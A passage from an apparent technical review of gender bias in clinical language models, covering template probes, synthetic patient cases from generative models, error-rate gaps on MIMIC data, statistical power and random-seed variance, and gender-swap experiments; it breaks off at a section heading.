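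Ordinary BERT scored 0.71, while the three biomedical models scored higher. ClinicalBERT scored 0.857, Clinical-Longformer (a model for longer texts, also trained on MIMIC-III) 0.9 and BioBERT 0.909. ClinicalBERT's top three diagnoses were pneumonia, HIV and anxiety for women, and pneumonia, HIV and diabetes for men. Kim and colleagues conclude that biomedical models show less gender bias than BERT.

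This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on notes strengthened the link between gender and illness, because the tests measure different things. A model could give diabetes twice the probability for men as for women and still list it for both, leaving the overlap unchanged. The overlap is also a coarse measure. If each list has about seven diagnoses, as in the paper's charts, one different word accounts for the whole gap between BERT and ClinicalBERT.

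In Kim and colleagues' case study, two measures gave opposite results. For coronary artery disease, they first hid the gender word, and female words had the higher probability (0.0000858 against 0.0000608). They then kept the gender word and measured how likely the rest of the sentence was, and the male version scored higher. Both results were reversed for cardiac catheterization, a procedure to examine or treat the heart through a thin tube. The first measure has no baseline like Kurita's, so any general preference for words such as "she" directly affects its results. Kim and colleagues recommend using more than one measure.

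### Patient cases written by generative models

Generative models such as GPT-4 can write a whole patient history, so researchers can ask for many cases of a disease and count the men and women. These tests concern general-purpose models, not models trained on intensive-care notes.

The design comes from *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 write 1,000 cases for each of 18 diagnoses, running ten prompts 100 times each, and compared the patients with published US figures. GPT-4 exaggerated the real differences between groups.

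Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, extended the method to seven open models and 20 diseases, producing 140,000 synthetic records. The table gives the percentage of records with a male patient for four of the models. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Disease | Men among real US patients | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B |
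|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 52.2% | 46.8% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 93.8% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 51.0% | 28.7% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| HIV | 81.1% | 47.6% | 98.5% | 78.9% | 94.4% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 24.2% | 16.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 21.5% |
| Major depression | 36.7% | 24.0% | 0.6% | 8.1% | 53.0% |

Some records have no gender, including 20.8% of Llama 2-13B's HIV cases, so the remainder is not all women. The larger models usually exaggerated the majority, and they turned a near-even split into an almost entirely male one. Huang, Wu and colleagues found that the skew grew with model size, but the trend was not statistically significant, and Yi-34B was an exception for multiple sclerosis and depression.

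A model could know the true ratio and still produce this result. If it writes the most typical patient each time, a 52% majority becomes nearly 100% over a thousand cases. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* and offer some evidence for it. They generated 36,000 cases with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early-2025 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 explained its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but cited no numbers. The share of women was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10 of 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 12 for DeepSeek-R1, the same number as for GPT-4 earlier.

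The sex that makes up most of a disease's patients does not explain every result. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, one model made 79.2% of its hypertension patients male, although men are 42.4% of such patients in China's national data. Another study found that GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 cardiovascular conditions, and its successor GPT-4o in 73% of them. Some models also generate mostly men when no disease is involved. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* reports that 64.7% of GPT-3.5's simulated patients and 92.8% of a GPT-4 model's were men, compared with 49% of the UK population.

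Prompt wording can also change the ratio of men to women. In *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions*, adding context to the prompt changed one model's adult cases from 1.5 men per woman to 1.8 women per man.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) had general-purpose models assign a sex to patients in cases that clinicians had written for 44 specialties. The models made almost all the psychiatric patients female, although depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. Zhang and colleagues' clinical model associated mental illness more with men, so results from general-purpose models don't reliably show even the direction of bias in a model trained on intensive-care notes.

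### From an association to a prediction

An association in a language model does not necessarily change the predictions of a classifier built on it. Kurita and colleagues tested the connection with a classifier that used BERT's output to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, if either. On average, it gave "neither" a probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. They then scored how strongly BERT linked each passage's topics to men, and compared the scores with the probability that the classifier matched a female pronoun to neither person. The rank correlation was 0.207, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is statistically significant but weak, although they describe the two as "highly correlated".

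The link could be weaker still in mortality prediction. A template hides the patient's gender, but 48 hours of nursing notes usually repeat "he" or "she" many times, so the model rarely has to guess it. The classifier is also trained on recorded deaths, so it can learn that "dnr" signals a high risk for both women and men, even if the underlying language model associates the term with men.

Zhang and colleagues measured both template scores and error gaps for diabetes, hypertension and heart disease, but they did not test whether a larger score went with a larger gap. Docking and colleagues likewise leave open whether skewed patient cases affect clinical decisions. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) argues that template scores alone cannot measure how cues in the surrounding text alter a model's internal representation of gender.

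## Error rates for men and women on held-out patients

Researchers test a model on held-out patients by training it on other patients, then comparing its predictions for the held-out patients with what happened to them. Counting the mistakes separately for women and men shows whether one gender gets worse predictions, which a fill-in-the-blank test cannot show. Two early studies of MIMIC-III notes concluded that women often got worse predictions. Later studies, most on other kinds of data, have found some gaps favoring women and others favoring men, and many of these gaps are small enough that chance could produce them.

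### Word frequencies and a higher error rate for women

In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (2019), Irene Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi predicted death in hospital from text alone, using 25,879 MIMIC-III stays of more than 48 hours and leaving out the discharge summaries. (John Chen, of the 2020 paper on equalized odds, is a different person.)

Their model is much simpler than BERT. It represents each patient's notes as one number for each of the 5,000 most frequent words. The number is high if the word occurs often in that patient's notes and rarely in other patients' notes. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of death. A penalty during training pushes the weights of unhelpful words to zero.

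The researchers trained the model on a random 80% of the stays, tested it on the other 20%, and did this 50 times with new random splits. The AUROC was 0.84 with the notes alone and 0.85 when they added age, race, gender and insurance type.

The model had a higher error rate for women than for men, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The paper charts both rates but does not give their values.

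"Error rate" here means the share of all patients for whom the yes-or-no prediction was wrong, so a missed death and a false alarm count the same. That share can differ between women and men even if recall and specificity do not:

error rate = p × (1 − recall) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Here p is the base rate. Suppose a model has a recall of 30% and a specificity of 98% for both genders, which is plausible for a cautious model of a rare outcome. With the corrected base rates from Zhang and colleagues' mortality cohort, the result per 1,000 patients is:

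| | Base rate | Missed deaths | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13.62% | 95 | 17 | 11.3% |
| Men | 12.89% | 90 | 17 | 10.8% |

The model has the same recall and specificity for both genders, but its error rate is half a percentage point higher for women because a larger share of them die. When recall and specificity are equal across genders, the gap in error rates is the difference in death rates multiplied by (specificity − recall). A model that flagged no one would have an error rate equal to the death rate, so its gap would be the full 0.73-point difference in death rates.

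The paper's results for insurance fit this explanation. In intensive care, patients with public insurance die more often than those with private insurance, and the model made more errors for them. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days from 4,214 psychiatric notes at a New England hospital. There, privately insured patients returned more often, and the model made more errors for them. Chen and colleagues propose that predictions from notes are better for whichever group uses a service more regularly. They name publicly insured patients as that group in intensive care, but the intensive-care model did worse for those patients.

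The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. The 50 test sets, of about 5,176 stays each, give roughly 259,000 predictions from only 25,879 stays, so each stay was tested about ten times. The paper does not say how the intervals were calculated. If the calculation treated the 50 error rates as independent, the intervals are about three times narrower than if each stay had counted once.

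With an error rate near 11% and the usual MIMIC-III share of men, testing every stay once would give the gap between women and men a margin of error of about ±0.8 percentage points. Treating the splits as independent would shrink that margin to about ±0.25, so a half-point gap like the one in the table would look clearly significant when it was not. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a model that performs worse for women, but also with one whose recall and specificity are the same for both genders.

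### What the notes were about

Chen and colleagues also examined whether notes about women and men cover different subjects. They used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, to extract 50 topics from the notes, and then measured how prominent each topic was in the notes about each gender.

| Notes | Topic | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Substance use | 0.027 | 0.011 |
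| Intensive care | Pulmonary disease | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Psychiatric | Substance abuse | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Psychiatric | General depression | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Psychiatric | Treatment-resistant depression | 0.015 | 0.025 |

They suggest that the result for pulmonary disease may reflect the known underdiagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in women. But underdiagnosis would more likely lead to fewer mentions of lung disease in women's notes, not more. A simpler explanation is that women in this database have the diagnosis more often. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 13.89% of women and 12.15% of men have it, once the transposed columns are corrected.

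The topics in the notes differ by gender, but the mortality model did not use these topics. Chen and colleagues write that the topic differences align with women's higher error rates in the psychiatric data, where the gender gap was not statistically significant. They did not test whether patients whose notes featured a particular topic got worse predictions.

### Fifty-seven predictions from one BERT model

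Zhang and colleagues measured recall, specificity and the share flagged separately, which avoids the problem with a single error rate. Their classifiers use mostly text, plus age and three severity scores. For each of the 57 tasks, they randomly resampled the test patients 1,000 times, recalculated each gap in every resample, and used the spread of the results to judge whether the gap was statistically significant.

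| Measure | Tasks with a significant gender gap | Higher for men | Higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Share flagged | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Specificity | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise recall and conclude that the gaps favour men, the majority group. Eight of the 13 significant gaps favour men, which is weak support for that conclusion. If each gap were equally likely to favour men or women, eight or more would favour men about 29% of the time.

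The specificity result is more lopsided, since by chance 16 or more of the 20 tasks would favour men less than 1% of the time. Both percentages are rough, because the tasks share patients and each diagnosis appears twice. Among patients without a condition, women got more false alarms than men, and this pattern is therefore more consistent across the table than any tendency to miss more illness in women.

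Differences in base rates may explain some of this. Women have the higher base rate in 32 of the 57 tasks once the transposed columns are corrected, and by Chouldechova's formula a higher base rate raises the false-positive rate when PPV and recall are equal for men and women.

The results by insurance type suggest that something else may also be involved. Patients on Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers people over 65, had higher recall in 85% of the tasks with a significant recall gap, but lower specificity in 94% of those with a significant specificity gap. A model that gives one group higher risk scores overall would produce this pattern, because it would find more of the patients who have the condition but also raise more false alarms. For gender, both recall and specificity tend to be higher for men, which would happen if the model separated sick patients from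 healthy ones less well among women. Comparing AUROC by gender would test this, but the paper's appendix gives AUROC only for all patients together.

### Whether death is one of the 13 tasks

Zhang and colleagues identify the 13 tasks with significant recall gaps only in a bar chart, and their text and appendix tables do not state whether in-hospital mortality is one of them. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) name shock (a dangerous fall in blood flow to the organs) as one of the tasks with the largest disparities in Zhang and colleagues' results, but they do not say which groups the disparities are between.

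For mortality, a gap between men and women would have to be large to be statistically significant. Amir and colleagues, who prepared the data with the same code, had 1,438 men and 1,153 women in their mortality test set. At the corrected base rates, about 185 of the men and 157 of the women died. If a model flagged around 60% of the deaths, recall for men and women would have to differ by more than ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The lack of a significant gap would therefore not show that the model found deaths equally well in both groups.

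The importance of a gap also varies across the other tasks. The AUROC is 93.5% for acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke) when the classifier has all the notes, including discharge summaries that may name the diagnosis. It is 55.7%, barely better than guessing, for "other lower respiratory disease" when the classifier has only the first note. A recall gap in the second case matters little, because the classifier is too weak to use for either gender.

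The count of 13 is not robust. Correcting for the number of tests leaves six significant recall gaps, most of which favour women. When Amir and colleagues reran about half of the tasks with 100 random seeds, they found an average of three significant gaps.

### Adding gender to the inputs

Zhang and colleagues' classifiers had no gender field, so their results don't show whether including one helps or harms women. Karim, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, using a method they call DiffImp (differential impact testing). They trained each model four times: with no demographic information, with gender, with race, and with both.

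Their inputs are 17 structured measurements, such as blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature, from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The data come from 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, a database that covers many hospitals. For BERT, the researchers averaged the measurements over four 12-hour windows and wrote the averages as text, so BERT's input is text but not clinical notes. They compared it with two much smaller networks designed for time series, an LSTM and a Transformer.

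Demographic information had no consistent effect on recall among patients who died. On MIMIC-III, it raised BERT's recall from 0.52 to 0.55 but lowered the LSTM's from 0.62 to 0.56 and the Transformer's from 0.58 to 0.52. On eICU, it lowered BERT's from 0.49 to 0.40. Gender alone mostly changed recall in the same direction for women and men. On MIMIC-III, recall rose slightly for both with BERT and fell for both with the LSTM and the Transformer. On eICU, it fell for both with BERT.

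Women and men differed more in how often a prediction switched after the researchers added gender:

| Switch, with the Transformer model | Database | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death to survival, correct | MIMIC-III | 2.69% | 5.07% |
| Survival to death, incorrect | MIMIC-III | 3.47% | 2.71% |
| Death to survival, incorrect | eICU | 1.36% | 0.90% |

On MIMIC-III, all three models switched more women than men from predicted death to predicted survival. This was true of both the correct switches and the incorrect ones, which are newly missed deaths. On eICU, the Transformer had the opposite result, with more newly missed deaths among men.

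Karim and colleagues stress that the MIMIC-III switches go against the training data, in which women died slightly more often. They give men's death rate as 11.14% but men's survival rate as 87.86%, which would make the death rate 12.14%. Women's death rate is 12.56%, so the difference is either 1.4 or 0.4 percentage points.

A larger problem is that the study has no control. Two versions of a network trained on identical inputs will also disagree about some patients, because training involves chance. To show that gender caused the switches, the researchers would need to train the gender-free model twice and count how many predictions changed between the two versions. They acknowledge that some switches may come from differences between separately trained models.

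Each version also had its own cut-off. For the LSTM on MIMIC-III, the cut-off ranged from 0.17 to 0.28, and that change alone would switch some predictions. Each setting had only three training runs, and the differences in performance were not statistically significant.

### Diabetes predicted from notes at two hospitals

A newer study does use text, but it predicts type 2 diabetes instead of death. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used notes from patients' past visits to predict who would develop the disease. They removed notes written after the diagnosis and tested the models on MIMIC-IV and on records from a private American hospital.

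They also matched each test patient who had diabetes with one who did not, by age, gender and race. The base rates for women and men in the test sets should therefore be close, so they are unlikely to explain any gap.

The researchers compared four models. HiTGNN builds a graph of the events in each note and the order in which they happened. CLSTM processes the medical concepts from each note in sequence. The third is a small version of Meta's Llama, fine-tuned to answer "true" or "false". In REVEAL, a larger Llama model produces ten predictions with explanations, a smaller one scores them, and a vote among the best-scoring predictions decides the final one. The table gives women's recall minus men's, in percentage points.

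| Model | Private hospital | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| HiTGNN | 0 | +12 |
| CLSTM | 0 | +20 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | +6 | +19 |
| REVEAL | +6 | −10 |

On MIMIC-IV, three models found a larger share of the women with diabetes than of the men with diabetes, and one did the reverse. At the private hospital, two models had no gap and two had a slight gap in favour of women. The direction of the gap varied between models tested on the same patients, and its size varied between hospitals.

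Small test sets could explain much of this variation. The MIMIC-IV test set has only 147 patients with diabetes. If about half were women and recall was about 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 16 points either way. The gaps of +12 and −10 are within that range, and the gaps of +19 and +20 are just outside it. The private hospital's test set has 356 patients with diabetes, so the margin is about ten points, and all four of its gaps are smaller.

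Chaturvedi and colleagues also gave the larger Llama model prompts that contained a patient's gender and no medical information. Some of its explanations gave women a lower risk of diabetes than men, which is correct, and others gave men the lower risk. Including demographic details in the ordinary prompts increased the gender imbalance at the private hospital and reduced it on MIMIC-IV.

### Death predicted from structured data

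Most recent comparisons of death prediction use structured data. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), the journal version of *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues trained several models on the first 24 hours of measurements and compared AUROC across groups defined by ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and insurance. Models tended to rank patients less accurately in groups with higher death rates. If women die slightly more often than men in intensive care, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' MIMIC-III cohort, this pattern would make the rankings slightly less accurate for women.

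*Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) reports that its model for predicting death had an AUROC of 0.864 for 15,671 women and 0.877 for 19,544 men, but the confidence intervals overlap. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) found that a model predicting death within 14 days performed consistently across sex. The study covers 143,049 patients on general medical wards, not in intensive care, at seven hospitals in the Toronto area.

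Al Noman and colleagues instead compare recall across combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, using a MIMIC-IV model that they adjusted on a demographically balanced sample of patients. The table gives total deaths in each group, excluding combinations with fewer than five.

| Patients | Women who died | Recall, women | Men who died | Recall, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 132 | 71% | 172 | 77% |
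| Black, on Medicare | 18 | 94% | 11 | 73% |
| All combinations with at least five deaths | 211 | 79% | 257 | 82% |

Among white patients, the model missed a larger share of deaths in women than in men, but the six-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points. Among Black patients on Medicare, it missed a larger share of deaths in men, but only 11 of those men died, so changing one prediction would change their recall by nine points.

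The model also raised fewer false alarms for white women, flagging 19% of those who survived compared with 22% of white men who survived, although almost the same share of each group died (10.2% and 10.1%). It seems to have given white women somewhat lower scores overall, but in Zhang and colleagues' tasks, women more often had the extra false alarms. A lower cut-off for white women could narrow their recall gap in Al Noman and colleagues' model, but it would not help if a model were worse at telling sick from healthy women than sick from healthy men.

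## How stable the measured gaps are

Repeating one of these studies could give a different gap even if the researchers changed nothing on purpose, because the test set would contain different patients and a newly trained model would make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the test patients of a single trained model, so the intervals account for chance in which patients are tested but not for differences between training runs.

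### The margin of error for recall

Recall counts only the patients who died, so its precision depends on the number of deaths. The benchmark mortality test set, as John Chen and colleagues describe it, has 1,415 women and 1,778 men. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, reran the benchmark's original model, which uses 17 measurements such as heart rate and no notes, and report that 11.56% of the test patients died. At that rate, about 164 of the women and 206 of the men died. If recall is r for both genders, the 95% margin of error for the gap is:

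1.96 × √( r(1−r)/164 + r(1−r)/206 )

At a recall of 60%, the margin of error on the gap is 10 points either way. If a study measured a gap of 6 points in men's favour, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in women's favour to 16 in men's. At a recall of 80%, the margin is about 8 points. As a check, the same method applied to all the deaths together gives almost exactly the interval that Röösli and colleagues obtained by resampling, 21.1% to 29.9% around a recall of 25.5%.

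Specificity can be measured much more precisely than recall because most patients survive. At a specificity of 90%, the margin of error for the gap is 2.2 points. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues found more significant gaps in specificity than in recall.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of test patients that such a comparison needs:

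n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( v/s + v/(1−s) ) / gap², where v = r(1−r)/p

Here, s is women's share of the test patients, p is the death rate, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the given size. The table applies the formula to the benchmark, again with a recall of about 60%.

| True recall gap | Chance that the benchmark test set shows a significant gap | Test patients needed for an 80% chance |
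|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9% | 73,400 |
| 5 points | 16% | 26,400 |
| 10 points | 50% | 6,600 |
| 15 points | 83% | 2,900 |

The design would therefore miss most five-point gaps and half of ten-point gaps. A reliable test for a five-point gap would need about 26,400 patients, but the whole benchmark cohort, including training patients, has only 21,139 stays. Recruiting equal numbers of women and men would lower the requirement only to about 26,100, because the main limit is the small number of deaths.

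The margin of error on the recall gap between women and men is wider for rarer diagnoses. Amir and colleagues tested diagnosis prediction on 2,167 women and 2,752 men. If recall were 60%, the margin would be about four points for hypertension, which 41% of patients have, and ten for shock, which 7% have.

### Testing 57 tasks at once

At the usual 5% threshold, about three of 57 tasks would show a significant gap by chance even if the model treated women and men identically. Because the tasks share test patients, several could show a gap together if the test set happened to include many women whose notes were hard to interpret. This makes unusually high counts more likely but does not change the expected number. Zhang and colleagues found 13 significant recall gaps, still well above the three expected by chance.

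In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/57. All results up to that rank count as significant. For six gaps to count, for example, the sixth-smallest p-value must be below about 0.005.

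After the correction, 6 of the 13 gaps in recall between men and women remain, as do 23 of the 25 gaps in the share of patients flagged and 16 of the 20 gaps in specificity. Recall is calculated from the fewest patients, so some of the seven recall gaps that did not remain may be real gaps that the test set was too small to confirm.

Errors in the appendix table make the direction of the gaps uncertain. It lists 30% of the six recall gaps as favouring men, but no whole number out of six gives 30%. The closest is two out of six, so the evidence that most of them favour women is shaky. It also lists 67% of the 23 gaps in the share flagged as favouring men, although only nine of the original 25 did. Three of the counts for insurance groups rise after the correction, which is impossible if both analyses used the same p-values. The specificity figure fits the original results, with 13 of the 16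 remaining gaps favouring men.

### Training the same model again

A neural network's starting parameters are random, and so is the order in which it processes the training patients. A number called a random seed determines both, so researchers can repeat a run exactly or change only the seed.

Amir and colleagues trained classifiers on top of a clinical BERT to predict death and 25 diagnoses, using 1,000 pairs of random seeds. They then compared the models whose validation AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, which most researchers would consider equally good. These models differed widely in how well they ranked patients in particular groups, especially the smaller ethnic groups. Amir and colleagues found no sign that better overall performance came at the expense of any group.

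Part of this variation comes from the small test groups. When Amir and colleagues reduced every group to the size of the smallest, results for the majority groups became just as variable. For the diagnoses, the smallest group is the 95 Asian patients, about seven of whom would have shock if it were as common among them as among everyone else.

They also reran Zhang and colleagues' gender comparison on 29 of the 57 tasks, with 100 seeds. The table shows how many tasks had a significant gap. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

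| Measure | Zhang and colleagues, 57 tasks | Same, after correction | Amir and colleagues, 29 tasks | Share of those gaps favouring men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 | 6 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 68% ± 25% |
| Share flagged | 25 | 23 | 11.2 ± 2.0 | 39% ± 8% |
| Specificity | 20 | 16 | 9.5 ± 2.0 | 77% ± 10% |

Amir and colleagues reran half the tasks, the mortality task and the diagnoses predicted from the first note, so they expected about half as many gaps. They found about half as many for the share flagged and for specificity, but less than a quarter as many for recall. The three recall gaps they found are only about twice the 1.5 that chance alone would produce in 29 tests. The recall gaps may have been concentrated in the tasks they left out, which use all the notes. The finding that women without a condition get more false alarms than men without it is more stable. However, all 100 runs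 used the same test patients, so this stability might not carry over to new ones.

Amir and colleagues tried choosing seeds for fairness as well as performance, using three rules. None gave a statistically significant improvement, because a model with small gaps on the validation patients often had large ones on the test patients.

They did not retest any debiasing method, although Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, cite them as having done so. Their results are still relevant to debiasing claims, such as the report by Zhang and colleagues that debiasing reduced the number of significant recall gaps from 13 to nine. If that number varies by 1.2 across seeds for 29 tasks, it would vary by roughly 1.7 to 2.4 for 57 tasks, and the difference between two runs would vary by 2.4 to 3.4. A drop of four is not much larger than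 the difference that might occur between two runs of the same method.

Ganesh and colleagues studied the source of such variation in a non-medical task. They trained small networks 50 times to predict income from US census data and measured the gap in error rates between women and men. The gap varied widely between runs, while F1 varied much less, even with three standard methods for reducing bias. Nearly all the variation came from the order of the training data, and the gap changed even between passes through the data within a single run. By choosing the order for one final pass, they could make the gap larger or smaller with little effect on overall performance.

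A study of speech models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), compared the two kinds of chance. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results from six seeds spread 2.7 times wider than the interval calculated from a single run. The ratio may differ for hospital notes, where test groups are small and the single-run interval is already wide.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Language models that generate text add another source of chance, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with identical wording each time. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs overall, ranging from 2.2% for transfer to intensive care to 17.9% for a warning about controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.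 Taking a majority vote over five answers removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model.

This matters for gender swaps, which count how often a decision changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision:

expected share of changed decisions = average rate of self-disagreement + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends intensive care 30% of the time when the record lists the patient as a man and 40% when it lists the same patient as a woman. If each record were run twice without changes, the two decisions would differ 42% of the time for the man and 48% for the woman, an average of 45%. If the gender were swapped between runs, they would differ 46% of the time. The ten-point gender gap raises the rate of changed decisions by only one point, so a rate no higher than the model's own noise is not evidence of fairness. The direction of the changes is more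 informative. In every 100 swaps, the model would recommend intensive care for only the woman in 28 and for only the man in 18.

Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 12% of its triage answers when gender and first name were swapped, but they had no such baseline, so some of those changes may be noise.

### Combined groups and a change of measure

Al Noman and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. They trained an LSTM on structured MIMIC-IV data, without notes, and tested it on 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death. Reweighting, one of the methods they compared, raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the deaths.

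This loss of recall is hard to see in accuracy because most patients survived. A model that found 30% of the deaths and raised no false alarms would be wrong about 346 of the 4,400 patients, an accuracy of 92%. One that found 80% of the deaths but wrongly flagged a quarter of the survivors would be wrong about 1,075, an accuracy of 76%. The reweighted model's AUROC stayed high, so a cut-off lower than the 0.5 used for every model would probably restore much of its recall. Differences between the methods at a shared cut-off therefore partly reflect how high each one's scores tend to be.

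The study also divides patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, because an average over one attribute can hide differences within it. Recall for Black patients overall was 80.5%, but the model predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare and two of five among Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 95% intervals for recall in those two groups are about 74% to 99% and 12% to 77%. In a single comparison, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the 30 groups form 435 possible pairs, so a difference this large is easy to find by chance among them.

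The median group has only five deaths. If the usual recall is 80%, the model would have to miss four of the five before its recall for that group was clearly lower. In a group with one death, even missing that death would not be clear evidence of lower recall. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the share of patients flagged in a group of a given size must be before a test can detect a difference.

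Al Noman and colleagues argue that averages also hide differences among larger groups, and their data support this better for false alarms than for recall. Among white patients, recall in the four largest groups ranged from 68% to 78%, but each group had only 41 to 101 deaths, and chance would produce a range at least that wide. The false-alarm rate differed more by insurance than by gender. It was 22% for women and 23% for men on Medicare, and 15% for women and 19% for men in the "other" insurance category.

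Adjusting a model for combined groups can also work better than adjusting for one attribute at a time. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025), which used data from two emergency departments, it reduced the share of missed admissions in subgroups by 4.5% more.

### A second hospital

Röösli and colleagues found no notable gender difference in ranking or calibration when they tested the benchmark model in Boston. They then ran it on 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford. The model predicted an average risk of death of 7.0%, but 10.2% of patients died, and it understated the risk more for women than for men. One likely reason is that women's and men's death rates differed more at Stanford (11.6% and 9.2%) than in the Boston cohort (13.5% and 13.0%). When they retrained the model on Stanford's patients,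 it tended to rank women more accurately than men, but it still understated women's risk more. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, which covers 179 American hospitals, recommends that guidelines for evaluating such models explicitly require results by subgroup.

### What a sound comparison would need

Researchers could easily remove some of these weaknesses. The classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' design are small networks on top of a fixed BERT, so training each one with many seeds takes little computation. An interval for the gap should then reflect the choice of both test patients and seed. A study should also name its main measure and cut-off in advance, correct for the number of tasks and groups it tests, and report recall, false alarms and calibration together.

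An evaluation should also state how large a gap would matter. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who want to show that a model is fair can reverse the usual test, so that the data must rule out an unacceptable gap. The benchmark test set has a margin of error of ten points for the gap in recall, so it could not rule out a five-point gap even if the measured gap were zero.

A sample with more deaths would need data from more hospitals, which would also show whether a gap is specific to one hospital. Adding hospitals is hardest for models that use notes, because most of the intensive-care notes available to outside researchers come from Beth Israel Deaconess.

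## Experiments that change only the patient's gender

In a gender swap, researchers run the model on each record and on a copy with only the gender words changed, so a consistent difference between the two outputs must come from those words. Unlike a comparison of recall, this test uses every patient, including those who survived, and doesn't require the true outcome.

### Three BERT models and 9,829 admission notes

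Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, ran this experiment on models that predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. They used three versions of BERT: BioBERT; CORe, which is BioBERT further pretrained to predict patients' outcomes; and PubMedBERT, which was pretrained only on biomedical articles. They fine-tuned all three on the same training notes, whereas Zhang and colleagues had kept BERT's parameters fixed. The models ranked patients by risk of death about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.826 and 0.843.

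Most notes open with a similar description of the patient. Van Aken and colleagues collected the wordings that clinicians used for gender in the training notes. A program then substituted these wordings into each of the 9,829 test notes and changed every pronoun. They made a female, a male and a transgender version of each note, and averaged the predicted risk of death for each gender.

| Version of the notes | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
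|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |

The average predicted risks for male and female versions differ by 0.2 points for PubMedBERT and BioBERT and 0.6 points for CORe, and PubMedBERT's average is higher for the female version. The choice of model affects the prediction far more than the patient's gender does, since PubMedBERT's average is almost three times BioBERT's for the same patients. About 11.5% of adult admissions in MIMIC-III ended in death, so PubMedBERT probably overstates the risk by a wide margin.

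All three models gave the transgender version the lowest risk. Only seven training notes mention a transgender patient, and van Aken and colleagues suggest that the models learned the lower risk because most of these patients were young. They warn that the lower predictions could harm older transgender patients. Some of the drop may also come from putting an unusual word in the opening line. In a separate test, adding any ethnicity to a note lowered the average risk in all three models, by up to 0.8 points for CORe.

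The models' diagnosis predictions also changed little. The differences between their predictions for men and women were about ten times smaller than the differences in the training data. For example, chronic ischemic heart disease is more common among the men in MIMIC-III, but changing the gender words reproduced only a small part of this difference. The rest of the note probably explains much of this, because the word "man" adds little information if the note already lists a bypass operation and heart drugs. PubMedBERT, the most accurate of the three models, was also the most sensitive to gender words.

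### What the small shifts imply for the recall gaps

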